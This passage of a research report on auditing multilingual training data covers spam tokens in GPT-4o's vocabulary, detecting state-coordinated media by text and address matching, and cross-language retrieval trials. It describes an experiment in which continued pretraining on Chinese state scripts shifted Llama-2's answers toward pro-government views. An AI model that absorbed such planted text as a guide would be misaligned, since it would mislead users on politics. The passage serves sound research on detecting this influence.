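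To check the estimate, the team mixed such pages into the Pile at 0.5% and built a new tokenizer. The name's token number was 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o's vocabulary (185,946), and other proportions gave clearly different numbers. But the check used 0.5% of the whole Pile, which is mostly English, while the estimate was 0.5% of only the Chinese part of OpenAI's text. If Chinese were a tenth of that text, the estimated pages would make up 0.05% of the total, a tenth of the share used in the check.

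The paper also reports that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello". Their token numbers differ by only 1.4%, so the fitted formula should give them almost the same frequency. The 2.6 is probably the ratio of the amounts of text the two tokens account for, since the name has five characters and 您好 has two.

A larger uncertainty is whether GPT-4o was trained on this text. Yang and colleagues point out that developers build the vocabulary separately from the model's training data. OpenAI could have built the tokenizer from raw web text and then filtered the text used to train the model. GPT-4o's behaviour fits this explanation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones, and repeated 96% of normal tokens but only 54% of polluted ones. Models typically fail in this way on tokens that were rare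 in their training data. Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation, that the phrases appeared in pretraining but not in the later stages of training.

*What GPT-oss Leaks About OpenAI's Training Data* (2025) reports that OpenAI's later GPT-5 and gpt-oss models translated some of the strange Chinese tokens correctly and failed on many others, so their training data probably included at least some of these tokens. The models did better on tokens that appear more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, which hosts both spam and lists of terms for content moderators to block. Some of the phrases may have entered the training data through those blocklists.

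The vocabulary is good evidence that gambling and pornographic phrases were common in the text OpenAI used to build its tokenizer. The 0.5% figure is little more than a guess about GPT-4o's training data, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify it.

### Later vocabularies

OpenAI kept the same vocabulary for years. Zhang and colleagues note in the conference version of their paper that GPT-5 and gpt-oss still used it in August 2025. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss confirms that the model's tokenizer extends GPT-4o's. The Docs.rs documentation for *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, an independent software library, lists the same vocabulary for the whole GPT-5 series. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, reports that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 share a tokenizer family. None of these sources covers GPT-6, OpenAI's current generation.

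A developer can't simply delete tokens from an existing model's vocabulary, because the model has learned numbers for each one. The tokens can therefore remain after the text that produced them is gone from the training data, so their presence in a newer model is not evidence that its training data is still polluted.

### Finding words that translation can't supply

An auditor who translates an English list of obscene words into Chinese, however accurately, will miss 青青草, because no English list includes "green grass". The auditor will also miss 国产精品 for the same reason. It literally means "fine domestic products", but Yang and colleagues classify it as a term for Chinese-made pornography.

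Native speakers can supply some of these terms, and the labelling by Zhang and colleagues cost only about $430, based on 12 people working six hours each at the reported six dollars an hour. But the speakers were judging strings already taken from the vocabulary. They would probably have missed 青青草 if asked to write a list from memory, since they needed a search engine to recognise some of the terms.

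An auditor can find terms that nobody on the team knows by collecting known bad pages and looking for strings that are much more common there than in ordinary text. Suppose 青青草 appears on 150 of 1,000 known adult pages and on 50 of 100,000 ordinary ones. It is then 300 times as common on the adult pages (15% against 0.05%). If 在线 ("online") appears on 80% of the adult pages and 20% of the ordinary ones, it is only four times as common and ranks far lower. The auditor can then use the best new terms to find more pages and repeat the process. But a search that starts from gambling and adult pages is unlikely to find slang for drugs, so each subject needs its own starting pages.

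Odd frequencies can point to slang even without known bad pages. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, 青青草, a phrase about grass, is token 56,167, while 特朗普, the Chinese name for Donald Trump, is token 161,031. Under Zipf's law, the phrase would be nearly three times as common as the name of a US president, which is unusual enough to justify looking it up. With an open corpus, an auditor can count the strings directly and compare the counts with those in news or books. The method works only for very common strings, because a rare term for something dangerous would not stand out and would probably never become a token.

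Each new term also needs a check for innocent uses. An exact search for 青青草 finds 青青草原, the grassland where a popular Chinese children's cartoon about goats is set, and a ranked search on character pairs would return pages about lawns. Requiring a second term on the same page, such as 在线 or a gambling phrase, would remove many of these matches but would lower recall somewhat.

Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge matches in English. GPT-4o may be less reliable on Chinese pages because it could explain fewer than half of the Chinese phrases, although the rest of the page might make their meaning clear.

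## State media found by matching text and web addresses

An auditor who doesn't know which words to search for can look for known documents or websites instead. This works well for state media because governments publish them openly and in bulk, so researchers can collect the articles and list the sites. One 2026 study compared Chinese web pages with known state articles, and another from the same year looked for the web addresses of state outlets.

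### Comparing pages with known articles

Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX for text that the Chinese state had coordinated (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). They compared these documents with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's official study app, and with "scripted" articles, which the central government requires many newspapers to print.

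Newspapers don't mark scripted articles, so members of the team had identified them in earlier work. *Speaking with One Voice*, from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, describes how they looked for near-identical articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 Chinese newspapers between 2012 and 2022. Ordinary shared content, such as weather reports and football results, rarely appears in that many papers at once. The researchers also checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives.

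The team describes the matching on a companion web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*:

1. Software splits each document into words.
2. It lists every run of five consecutive words in the document.
3. It compares this list with the lists for the reference articles and calculates a cosine similarity, which is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they are identical.
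4. The document counts as a match if its highest similarity is at least 0.2.

If no run occurs twice in the same text, the formula is:

similarity = s / √(m × n)

Here s is the number of runs the two texts share, and m and n are the numbers of runs in each. The reference sentence in this invented example is "The town opened a new bicycle path on Monday". Each sentence has nine words and therefore five runs.

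| Sentence on a web page | Shared runs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "The town opened a new bicycle path on Monday" | 5 | 1.0 |
| "The town opened a new bicycle path in spring" | 3 | 0.6 |
| "The town opened one new bicycle path on Monday" | 1 | 0.2 |
| "A path for cyclists opened in town on Monday" | 0 | 0 |

Changing one word in the middle of the sentence breaks four of the five runs. The last sentence reports the same event in different words and scores zero, as a translation would.

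A threshold of 0.2 is stricter for whole articles than single sentences would suggest. Two 500-word articles have 496 runs each, so they need about 100 in common to match, for example from one copied passage of just over 100 words. The formula can still match a reprint surrounded by other text, as often happens on web pages. If a page contains a whole reference article, the similarity is the square root of the article's share of the page, so the article needs to make up only 4% of it. A complete 500-word article would match even on a page of 12,000 words. This assumes that the team compared each page with one reference article at a time. A short quotation would usually fall below the threshold.

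The method needs no query list, and the auditor doesn't have to know any slang. But it finds only text that nearly matches the wording in the reference collections. A reprint in traditional characters would score close to zero unless the software converted it first.

A match shows that a page shares a lot of wording with state-distributed text, whatever the subject. More than 60% of scripted articles are about politics and nationalism, but about 20% cover crime and crises, and one reported heavy rain in May 2012. A page that reprints a script at length to criticise it would also match.

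### What the team found in CulturaX

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was much higher for documents that named political leaders or institutions, reaching 24% for those with terms related to plenums, the meetings of the Party's Central Committee. This is some evidence that the matches are real, because the rate would not rise so steeply with political vocabulary if most of them came from menus, legal notices or other stock text.

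The team notes that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The ratio is this high partly because the corpus contains so little of Wikipedia. Wikipedia's share is about 0.04%, or roughly 56,000 of the 141 million documents with reliable web addresses, while Chinese Wikipedia has more than a million articles. Developers also often add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their training data, and a count of web pages would miss that copy.

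*Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*, a news release from UC San Diego, one of the universities involved, reports that only about 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites. A search for official web addresses would have missed the other 88%, about 2.7 million documents.

### What the text does to a model

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team continued the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model that Meta released in 2023 (*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*). They used three collections: scripted articles, other articles from state-controlled media, and general Chinese text from CulturaX. They asked each version questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining. If the extra text made no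 difference, each model would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

After extra training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in roughly 80% of comparisons. Other state media had a smaller effect, and general web text had a still smaller effect in the same direction. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team gives an example in which the original model said that China was autocratic and the retrained model said that it was a democratic country.

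The experiment probably overstates how much the same articles would affect a model trained on an ordinary corpus. The team warns that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. The added text also consisted entirely of scripted articles, while state-coordinated text makes up 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on English, so the model had seen little other Chinese text to offset the new articles.

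The change also spread to languages that were not in the extra text. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with simplified Chinese. Part of this spread is transfer between languages, but the spread to traditional Chinese is mostly transfer between two scripts for the same language. The effect was weaker when the team asked in English than in Chinese. Because the change can spread between languages, an auditor who searched only the Japanese part of a corpus could miss the cause of a shift in the model's Japanese answers.

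### Signs in commercial models

Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested for state media indirectly. They gave models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and counted how often the models completed them. The models in the original paper, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, completed 3–10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases from general web text.

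In *Memorization Evidence*, the team repeated this test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found higher rates. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, up from 64, and the new scoring accepts a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers have more chances to match. The scoring also counts a completion as a match even if nearly 40% of its characters differ from the original.

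The team also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions that were not about China, the result was no different from chance. In *Model Audit*, the team reran the comparison on nine newer models with 828 questions about six countries, using other language models as judges. Every model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Four of the six judges were also among the models tested. The team excluded questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%. The replication does not cover the GPT-6 models.

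The gap between a model's answers in different languages is also an imperfect measure of state media's influence. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.59, where 0.5 means no gap, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. A model that had absorbed state media equally in both languages would show no gap.

The same pattern appeared across 37 other countries that are each home to most speakers of their national language. Models tended to describe the governments of countries with less press freedom more favourably in the national language than in English. The team got the same result with newer models in *Cross-National Audit*. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much independent text is online in their languages.

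### Searching by web address

The second study, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), covers far more languages but searches for sources instead of text. It started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates government control of state and public media. The researchers used a language model to suggest a web address for each outlet's newspapers, channels and stations, then checked the suggestions by hand and searched for replacements where necessary. This produced 1,183 addresses in 173 countries.

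They then extracted every page in FineWeb and FineWeb2 that came from one of these addresses. Dropping countries and languages with few pages left 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages, about 79 million of them in English. Because the corpora contain repeated crawls of the same pages, the articles come from only 58 million different addresses. The 58 million figure describes how much state outlets published, while the 118 million figure describes what a model might be trained on.

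Searching by web address works in any language because these corpora store each page's address alongside its text. For example, a search for aljazeera.net finds Al Jazeera's Arabic pages without any Arabic in the query. Inflection, transliteration, slang and the choice of analyser don't affect the results. The search also finds pages with the wrong language label, but labels still affect the share calculated for each language, and Uyghur labels are often wrong.

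| Language in FineWeb2 | Pages | From state media | Of these, from government-controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Standard Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

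"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, so a high share doesn't necessarily indicate propaganda. All the state-media pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, come from independent outlets. None of the Uyghur state-media pages do, but 41.5% of them come from outlets without a rating. A page may also be backed by a government readers don't expect. For example, Radio Free Asia publishes in Uyghur but is funded by the US government, and State Media Monitor has classed its parent agency as government-controlled since 2025.

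The shares are high in small languages mainly because there is little other text. Uyghur's 17.8% is about 30,000 pages, while Russian's 1.0% is about 7 million. The share matters to a developer who wants the model to answer well in Uyghur, since about one page in six comes from a few outlets. An auditor who wants to know which state publishes the most text needs the counts. Russia has the most pages in languages other than English, at 6.2 million.

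Web addresses also let researchers track a source over time. In the English data, government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose sharply after mid-2024, mostly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers, which reduced those outlets' page counts several-fold. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year; with the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%. State media as a whole made up only 0.2–0.6% of the English pages in most crawls.

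### What an address list misses

A list of official sites misses reprints on other sites, and a list of current addresses can miss older pages from outlets that have changed address. Countries whose state media are mainly radio and television, such as India, have few or no pages. State Media Monitor covers openly state-linked outlets, so it probably leaves out covert networks such as the pro-Kremlin Pravda network.

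Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, tested how well a blocklist catches pages that support Russian propaganda. They translated queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives into nine languages, ran them on four search engines and had trained coders read a sample of the results. Of 2,183 pages, 388 supported the narrative in question. A blocklist that merged four public lists of Russian propaganda sites missed most of the 388, because many were on mainstream sites.

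Judging the text itself worked better. The best language model, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of 0.73, while trained classifiers reached about 0.5. Smaller language models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that endorsed it. People also found this hard, and agreement between coders was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The queries were designed to bring up these narratives, so the share of pages that supported them (18%) does not show how common such pages are in a training corpus.

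The Latvian company Tilde ran into the same limit when building TildeOpen, a model for 34 European languages (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026, *TildeOpen LLM*). It blocked web domains linked to Russian propaganda but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then automatically sorted that text into 200 topics and deleted the topics with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which made up about 5% of the Russian documents. This must also have removed independent war reporting and ordinary history pages. Tilde applied this step only to Russian, so similar articles in Serbian, Bulgarian or German would have stayed in unless they came from a blocked domain.

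### Why the two Chinese shares differ

The text search found state-coordinated material in 1.64% of Chinese documents, and the address search, which measures something different, found state media in 0.2%.

| | Search by text | Search by address |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | CulturaX | FineWeb2 |
| Chinese documents | 189.5 million | 636 million |
| What counts | Text close to scripted articles or the Party's app | Any page on a state outlet's site, from any country |
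| Reprints on other sites | Found | Missed |
| State articles outside the reference collections | Missed | Found |
| Share | 1.64% | 0.2% |

The address figure is also not a count of mainland propaganda. A quarter of the Mandarin pages came from independent outlets, and Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong all have state or public media that publish in Chinese. Outlets based in China supplied 419,000 non-English pages, which would be less than 0.07% of the Mandarin pages even if all of them were in Mandarin.

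Comparing results within CulturaX is fairer because the corpus and the definition stay the same. If 12% of the matched documents came from known government or news sites, an address search would have found about 0.2% of the Chinese documents instead of 1.64%. The FineWeb2 figure is also about 0.2%, but this is a coincidence because the two figures count different kinds of page.

An address search also finds text that matching misses. About 2.3 million Chinese documents, or 1.65% of those in the parts of CulturaX with reliable addresses, come from government sites. At most about 370,000 of the matched documents came from government or news sites, so roughly 2 million government pages did not match the reference articles. Many are probably notices and court reports, which an auditor may not want to count. The two searches find mostly different documents, and an auditor interested in all state-produced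 text would need both.

### Which content can be searched this way

Both methods work only if someone has already collected the text or listed the sites, which is nearly impossible for some kinds of sensitive content.

| Content | Known texts | Known addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Official state media | Yes, where someone has archived the articles | Yes |
| Covert propaganda networks | Some, after researchers expose a network | Until the network opens new sites |
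| Extremist manifestos and banned books | Yes, with a separate text for each translation | Few, because copies move around |
| Gambling and pornography | Some recurring spam phrases | Many, but they change often |
| Technical material on weapons | Some, but sharing a collection is itself a risk | Few |
| One person's private details | Yes, if that person supplies them | No |
| Threats and abuse in comments | Rarely, because people write new ones | No |

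An auditor can extend the coverage by combining the two methods. Waight and colleagues used newspaper archives and leaked directives to identify scripted articles, and few other countries offer both. But the articles that Li and colleagues extracted could serve as reference text in 114 languages. For example, an auditor could search the Belarusian corpus for other pages that share many five-word runs with the articles from state outlets. Sites with many matches could be added to the address list after a person checked that they reprint state articles rather than merely quote them.

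Neither method helps much with abusive comments or leaked personal records. A four-word insult is too short to contain a five-word run, and abusive comments can appear on any newspaper's website. An auditor looking for private details in general, rather than those of a particular person, has no reference text to match and must rely on patterns such as the format of an email address.

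## Translated queries and multilingual embeddings in retrieval trials

An auditor who has no known texts or addresses to match must search with queries, and the easiest way to cover other languages is to translate the English ones. Corpus audits rarely measure how much a translated query misses. Researchers in cross-language retrieval, which uses a query in one language to find documents in another, have measured this for decades on collections where people have judged which documents are relevant.

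### How the NeuCLIR trials score a search

The US standards agency NIST runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of trials in which teams test search systems on the same documents and queries. From 2022 to 2024, its NeuCLIR track tested English queries on news stories in Chinese, Persian and Russian. Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track*, describe a collection of 3.2 million Chinese, 2.2 million Persian and 4.6 million Russian documents from Common Crawl's news archive. Each trial has four steps:

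1. An assessor writes a topic in English, with a short title, a description and notes on what counts as relevant. One topic was about treating peanut allergy.
2. For each topic, every system returns a ranked list of 1,000 documents.
3. The organisers pool the top of every list (50 or 100 documents in 2024), and people who read the language judge the pooled documents.
4. The organisers score each list against these judgements.

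A document earns 3 points if its information belongs in the opening paragraph of a report on the topic, 1 point if it belongs further down, and 0 otherwise. The main measure, nDCG@20, rewards systems that put high-scoring documents near the top:

DCG = Σ g / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG@20 = DCG / (DCG of the best possible order)

The sum runs over the first 20 results, and g is the number of points for the document at rank i. A 3-point document adds 3 at rank 1, 1.5 at rank 3 and nothing at rank 21. A perfect list scores 1. The other measure, recall at 1,000, is the share of a topic's known relevant documents that appear anywhere in the list.

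### Results for news and for technical abstracts

*Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) reports on the last round, which included a harder task: searching 396,209 abstracts from Chinese academic journals. The table gives nDCG@20, with recall at 1,000 in brackets. All the BM25 searches used the topic's title and description as the query.

| Method | Chinese news | Persian news | Russian news | Chinese abstracts |
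|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries translated by people, BM25 | 0.370 (71.8%) | 0.439 (78.4%) | 0.358 (83.5%) | 0.309 (65.1%) |
| Queries translated by Google, BM25 | 0.424 (80.3%) | 0.452 (80.1%) | 0.378 (85.9%) | 0.257 (62.9%) |
| Documents machine-translated into English, BM25 | 0.439 (86.5%) | 0.459 (83.5%) | 0.367 (86.0%) | 0.266 (65.3%) |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.552 (94.7%) | 0.607 (91.7%) | 0.503 (96.8%) | 0.373 (83.8%) |
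| Several searches merged, then reordered by GPT-4 | 0.664 (99.3%) | 0.690 (97.4%) | 0.585 (98.5%) | 0.459 (92.2%) |

In news collections, machine-translated queries found 80–86% of the known relevant documents. Google's translations did better than human translations in all three languages. Lawrie and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the phrasing a native speaker finds most natural may not be the one newspapers use most.

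Multilingual embeddings had a recall of 92–97%, which is a recent improvement. In 2022, embedding systems had an average recall of only 46–50%, compared with 66–71% for systems that matched words, although the embedding average included some weak entries.

Of these tasks, searching technical abstracts is the closest to a search for specialised hazardous material, and every method did worse on it. Translated queries missed more than a third of the relevant abstracts. Human translations beat Google's on this task, probably because the graduate students who wrote the topics worked in the same fields and checked the Chinese versions themselves.

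### African languages and Tetun

Russian, Persian and Chinese have good translation software. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (Zuo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) covers languages with fewer good translation tools, using CIRAL, a collection of English questions and African news and blog passages. The scores are again nDCG@20, but they can't be compared with the NeuCLIR scores because the texts and questions differ.

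| Method | Hausa | Somali | Swahili | Yoruba | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries translated by Google, BM25 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 0.286 | 0.146 |
| Passages machine-translated into English, BM25 | 0.214 | 0.246 | 0.233 | 0.445 | 0.285 |
| NV-Embed-v2 embeddings | 0.136 | 0.263 | 0.290 | 0.471 | 0.290 |
| E5 embeddings | 0.291 | 0.278 | 0.326 | 0.415 | 0.327 |
| M3 embeddings | 0.388 | 0.351 | 0.402 | 0.425 | 0.392 |

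Bad translation explains only part of the low scores for translated queries. In *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Reranking with Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Adeyemi, Oladipo and colleagues (2023) compared Google's translations of the questions with human ones using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two translations share on a scale from 0 to 100. The Swahili translations scored 85.9, so they were nearly identical to the human versions, but the search still did badly.

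The passages translated into English may have done better partly because of the analyser. Adeyemi and colleagues ran them through an English analyser but split the African passages only at spaces, so searches miss inflected forms, as they do in the ROOTS tool's Niger-Congo index.

A searcher who doesn't know Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste, can miss relevant results by relying on machine-translated queries. In *Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval in Tetun for Ad-Hoc Search*, Araújo, de Jesus and Nunes (2026) took 59 queries written in Tetun, had volunteers translate them into English, Portuguese and Indonesian, and then translated them back into Tetun by machine. With the original queries, an average of 8.4 of the first ten results were relevant. With queries that had gone through English, the average was 5.8 using Google Translate, 5.0 using GPT-4.5 and 3.5 using Llama 3.3.

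The loss may be larger than it would be on full documents, because the team indexed only titles, where one wrong word can cause a missed match. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle Tetun better.

Translation scores were a poor guide to search results. When translating from English, GPT-4.5 had a higher BLEU score than Google (48.8 against 45.3), but searches using its translations found fewer relevant documents. Araújo and colleagues cite two earlier studies of other languages that also found no link between translation scores and search results. BLEU gives a wrong preposition the same weight as a wrong noun, but a search depends mostly on the nouns.

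### How a translated query goes wrong

*Amharic-English Cross-Language Question Answering Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2026) points out that a single mistranslated term can ruin a short query because few other words are left to match. Short queries also give the translator little context. In German, "bicycle gear" could be the cyclist's equipment (*Fahrradausrüstung*) or the gears (*Gangschaltung*). If the auditor means the gears and the translator picks the equipment, the search will return shops selling helmets. The longer query "bicycle gear slips on hills" would make the meaning clear. According to *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2025), web searches average fewer than 2.5 words, and entries on an auditor's word list are often just as short.

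A translator also returns only one form of each word. The Russian for "bicycle repair" is ремонт велосипеда, with "bicycle" in the genitive singular. An exact search for this phrase misses ремонт велосипедов ("repair of bicycles") and починить велосипед ("to fix a bicycle"). A ranked search with a good Russian analyser would match the first but not the verb in the second.

Rare technical terms fail in another way, because older translation systems often copied unknown words straight into the output. In *Assessing Wikipedia-Based Cross-Language Retrieval Models* (2014), translated queries that improved when a Wikipedia-based method was added contained 0.53 copied words on average, compared with 0.14 in queries that the method made worse.

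A modern translator is more likely to use a plausible general word, which is harder to notice. For "derailleur", the device that moves a bicycle chain between gears, it might give the German *Schaltung*, which also means an electrical circuit. Mechanics call a rear derailleur a *Schaltwerk*.

How much an auditor loses to translation depends on how well the translator handles the language. *Leveraging LLMs for Synthesizing Training Data Across Many Languages* (Thakur, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reports results for the opposite direction, with questions in seven languages and English passages. It compares Google's translator with an open one, OPUS-MT, using the same English search system. The answer appeared in the first 5,000 tokens of results for 69.6% of questions with Google's translations and 50.6% with OPUS-MT's. The two were almost equal for Finnish (62.4% and 61.8%) but far apart for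 Telugu (79.0% and 32.4%).

### Repairing the query

Instead of choosing one translation, a search can use several and weight them. Yang, Mayfield and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoff of Probabilistic Structured Queries for Cross-Language Information Retrieval*, describe a method that learns the weights from millions of sentences paired with their translations. It converts each foreign document into expected English words:

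P(w | D) = Σ P(w | v) × P(v | D)

Here w is an English word, v runs over the words in document D, P(v | D) is the share of the document made up of v, and P(w | v) is the probability that v translates as w. Suppose *Gang* makes up 2% of a German page and translates as "gear" 30% of the time. The page then counts as 0.6% "gear", so an English search for "gear" can find it, along with pages that use *Zahnrad* ("cogwheel") or *Ausrüstung* ("equipment").

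The 2024 NeuCLIR round included this method and another fix, which runs the search once, adds ten typical words from the top results to the query, and searches again. The table shows recall at 1,000.

| Query | Chinese news | Persian news | Russian news | Chinese abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title only, one Google translation | 71.9% | 71.8% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| Title only, several weighted translations | 84.8% | 85.4% | 79.7% | 65.6% |
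| Title and description, one Google translation | 80.3% | 80.1% | 85.9% | 62.9% |
| The same, with ten added words | 82.2% | 85.9% | 89.5% | 65.2% |
| Title and description, several weighted translations | 87.1% | 87.0% | 84.2% | 66.1% |

Weighted translations helped short queries most. They raised recall by about 13 points for Chinese and Persian news but lowered it slightly for Russian. The comparison isn't exact because the weighted method also used a different ranking formula from BM25. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which results improved as the number of translations grew, then got worse.

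When Google translated the queries, adding the description to the title raised recall by 3.5 to 8.4 points on the news collections. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from better translation, but Persian queries translated by people gained almost as much (7.8 points, compared with 8.3 for Google's translations), so most of the benefit probably came from having more words to match.

For exact search, the auditor has to write out the inflected forms. In the Russian example, the singular of ремонт has five different forms, and "bicycle" can be genitive singular or plural, which gives ten phrases for one meaning. None of these trials measured how much recall the extra forms add, though the Swahili result suggests they could add a lot in languages without a good analyser.

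Translating the query back into English is an easy way to catch words translated in the wrong sense. If *Fahrradausrüstung* comes back as "cycling equipment", the auditor can see the mistake. But a word that the translator copied unchanged comes back looking correct, and the check does not reveal synonyms missing from the query.

The evidence on human translation is mixed. Araújo and colleagues cite a test on the African collection in which queries translated by people scored 5.8 points higher on nDCG@20 (out of 100) than queries translated by Google. In NeuCLIR, human translations scored lower than machine translations on news but 5.2 points higher on technical abstracts. Native reviewers are probably most useful for supplying specialist words, as with the word lists in the Apertus searches.

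In *When the Journey Is as Important as the Goal*, Lind, Eberl and colleagues (2019) compared ways of choosing, translating and testing keywords for finding news about migration in seven languages. None of the resulting keyword lists fully agreed with human coders.

### How embeddings find text without shared words

A multilingual embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, or vectors, in whatever language. The usual measure of similarity multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an invented example:

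| Text | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| "bicycle repair" (the query) | 0.8, 0.6, 0 | – |
| "Fahrrad selbst reparieren" ("repairing a bicycle yourself") | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96 |
| "Bicycle race results" | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | 0.64 + 0 + 0 = 0.64 |

The German title, which neither exact nor ranked search could find with the English query, now ranks above the English page about racing.

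Developers usually start from a language model that has read text in many languages, then train it on questions paired with passages that answer them. For each question, the model compares the right passage with the wrong ones, which are often the answers to other questions in the same batch, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log( exp(s₊ / t) / Σ exp(s / t) )

Here s₊ is the similarity between the question and the right passage, the sum runs over all the passages, and t is a small constant. With t = 0.1 and only the two passages in the example, the loss is 0.04. If the model gave both passages the same similarity, the loss would be 0.69. Training on millions of pairs moves questions closer to their answers and further from other text.

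Most question-passage pairs used to train retrieval models are in English, which limits what the models learn about other languages. Thakur and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2 to write questions in 33 languages about Wikipedia passages, producing 28 million pairs. On the seven-language test, the best model trained only on English pairs found 44.0% of the answers. Adding about 15,000 human-written multilingual questions raised this to 59.6%, and training on 7 million of the PaLM 2 pairs instead raised it to 66.7%. Translating the questions with Google still did slightly better, at 69.6%.

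Thakur and colleagues also discarded training pairs that a classifier marked as adult content or sensitive subjects. This was reasonable for a general search tool, but an auditor wants to find that kind of text. If other developers filter their data the same way, embedding models may be worse at finding text about abuse and weapons than the news and science text in these trials. None of the trials tested this.

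The choice of model matters as much as the choice of method. On nine pairs of European languages, Zuo and colleagues found NV-Embed-v2 the best of five embedding models and E5 the worst by a wide margin. Translated documents did almost as well as the best embeddings on these pairs (0.308 against 0.323 on a ranking measure that runs from 0 to 1). On the four African languages, E5 came second and NV-Embed-v2 fourth. NV-Embed-v2 officially supports none of these four, yet it scored highest of all on Yoruba and lowest of the embedding models on Hausa. An auditor therefore needs a small test set in each language that matters, and can't rely on a model's average score or its list of supported languages.

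The trials also leave out romanised text. Embeddings may handle unusual spellings better than exact search does, because they don't require the characters to match, but a model trained on very little romanised Telugu has had few chances to learn what it means.

### A preference for English

When one index holds many languages, embedding models tend to rank documents partly by language. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) isolates this effect in E5 using collections that contain the same passages in several languages. For each query, the researchers retrieved 20 passages, deleted every version of the right answer and counted the languages of the rest. Since none of the remaining passages were relevant, an excess in the query's language shows that the model was matching language instead of meaning. The paper also describes a way to reduce this preference without retraining the model, by removing language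 information from finished vectors.

*Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) uses a different test, translating each document into the query's language and measuring how far it rises in the ranking. Documents in other languages usually ranked too low, but English ones were an exception, with preference scores close to the maximum. Models that reorder results show the same bias. In *All Languages Matter* (2026), about 60% of the documents that one widely used model selected were in English or the query's language.

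When an auditor searches in English, the two preferences combine, so English pages will tend to fill the top of the list even if the corpus holds equally relevant pages in Turkish.

NeuCLIR couldn't measure this because its collection contains no English, but it did show how hard it is to merge results across languages. One 2024 task required a single list covering Chinese, Persian and Russian. When a team trained a separate embedding model for each language and merged the results by score, recall was 82.7%. Models trained on all three languages together reached about 89%. Scores from separate models aren't on the same scale, so results in one language can crowd out the others.

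The auditor can avoid the competition by searching each language's documents separately, but this brings back the problem of wrong language labels. The auditor can also translate the query into each language before turning it into a vector. In NeuCLIR, embedding searches with Google-translated queries had a recall 0.5 to 1.8 points lower than searches with the original English queries, so translation reduces recall only slightly for languages that Google handles well.

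### What it would cost for a training corpus

Embedding models read text in pieces of limited length, often 512 tokens, and each piece needs its own vector. The published index of Apertus's training data covers 8.6 trillion tokens, so embedding all of it in 512-token pieces would take about 17 billion vectors.

| Storage per piece | Bytes per piece | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 numbers of one byte | 1,024 | 17 TB |
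| 1,024 numbers of four bytes | 4,096 | 69 TB |
| 4,096 numbers of four bytes, the vector length of NV-Embed-v2 | 16,384 | 275 TB |
| One 32-byte vector for every token | 16,384 | 275 TB |

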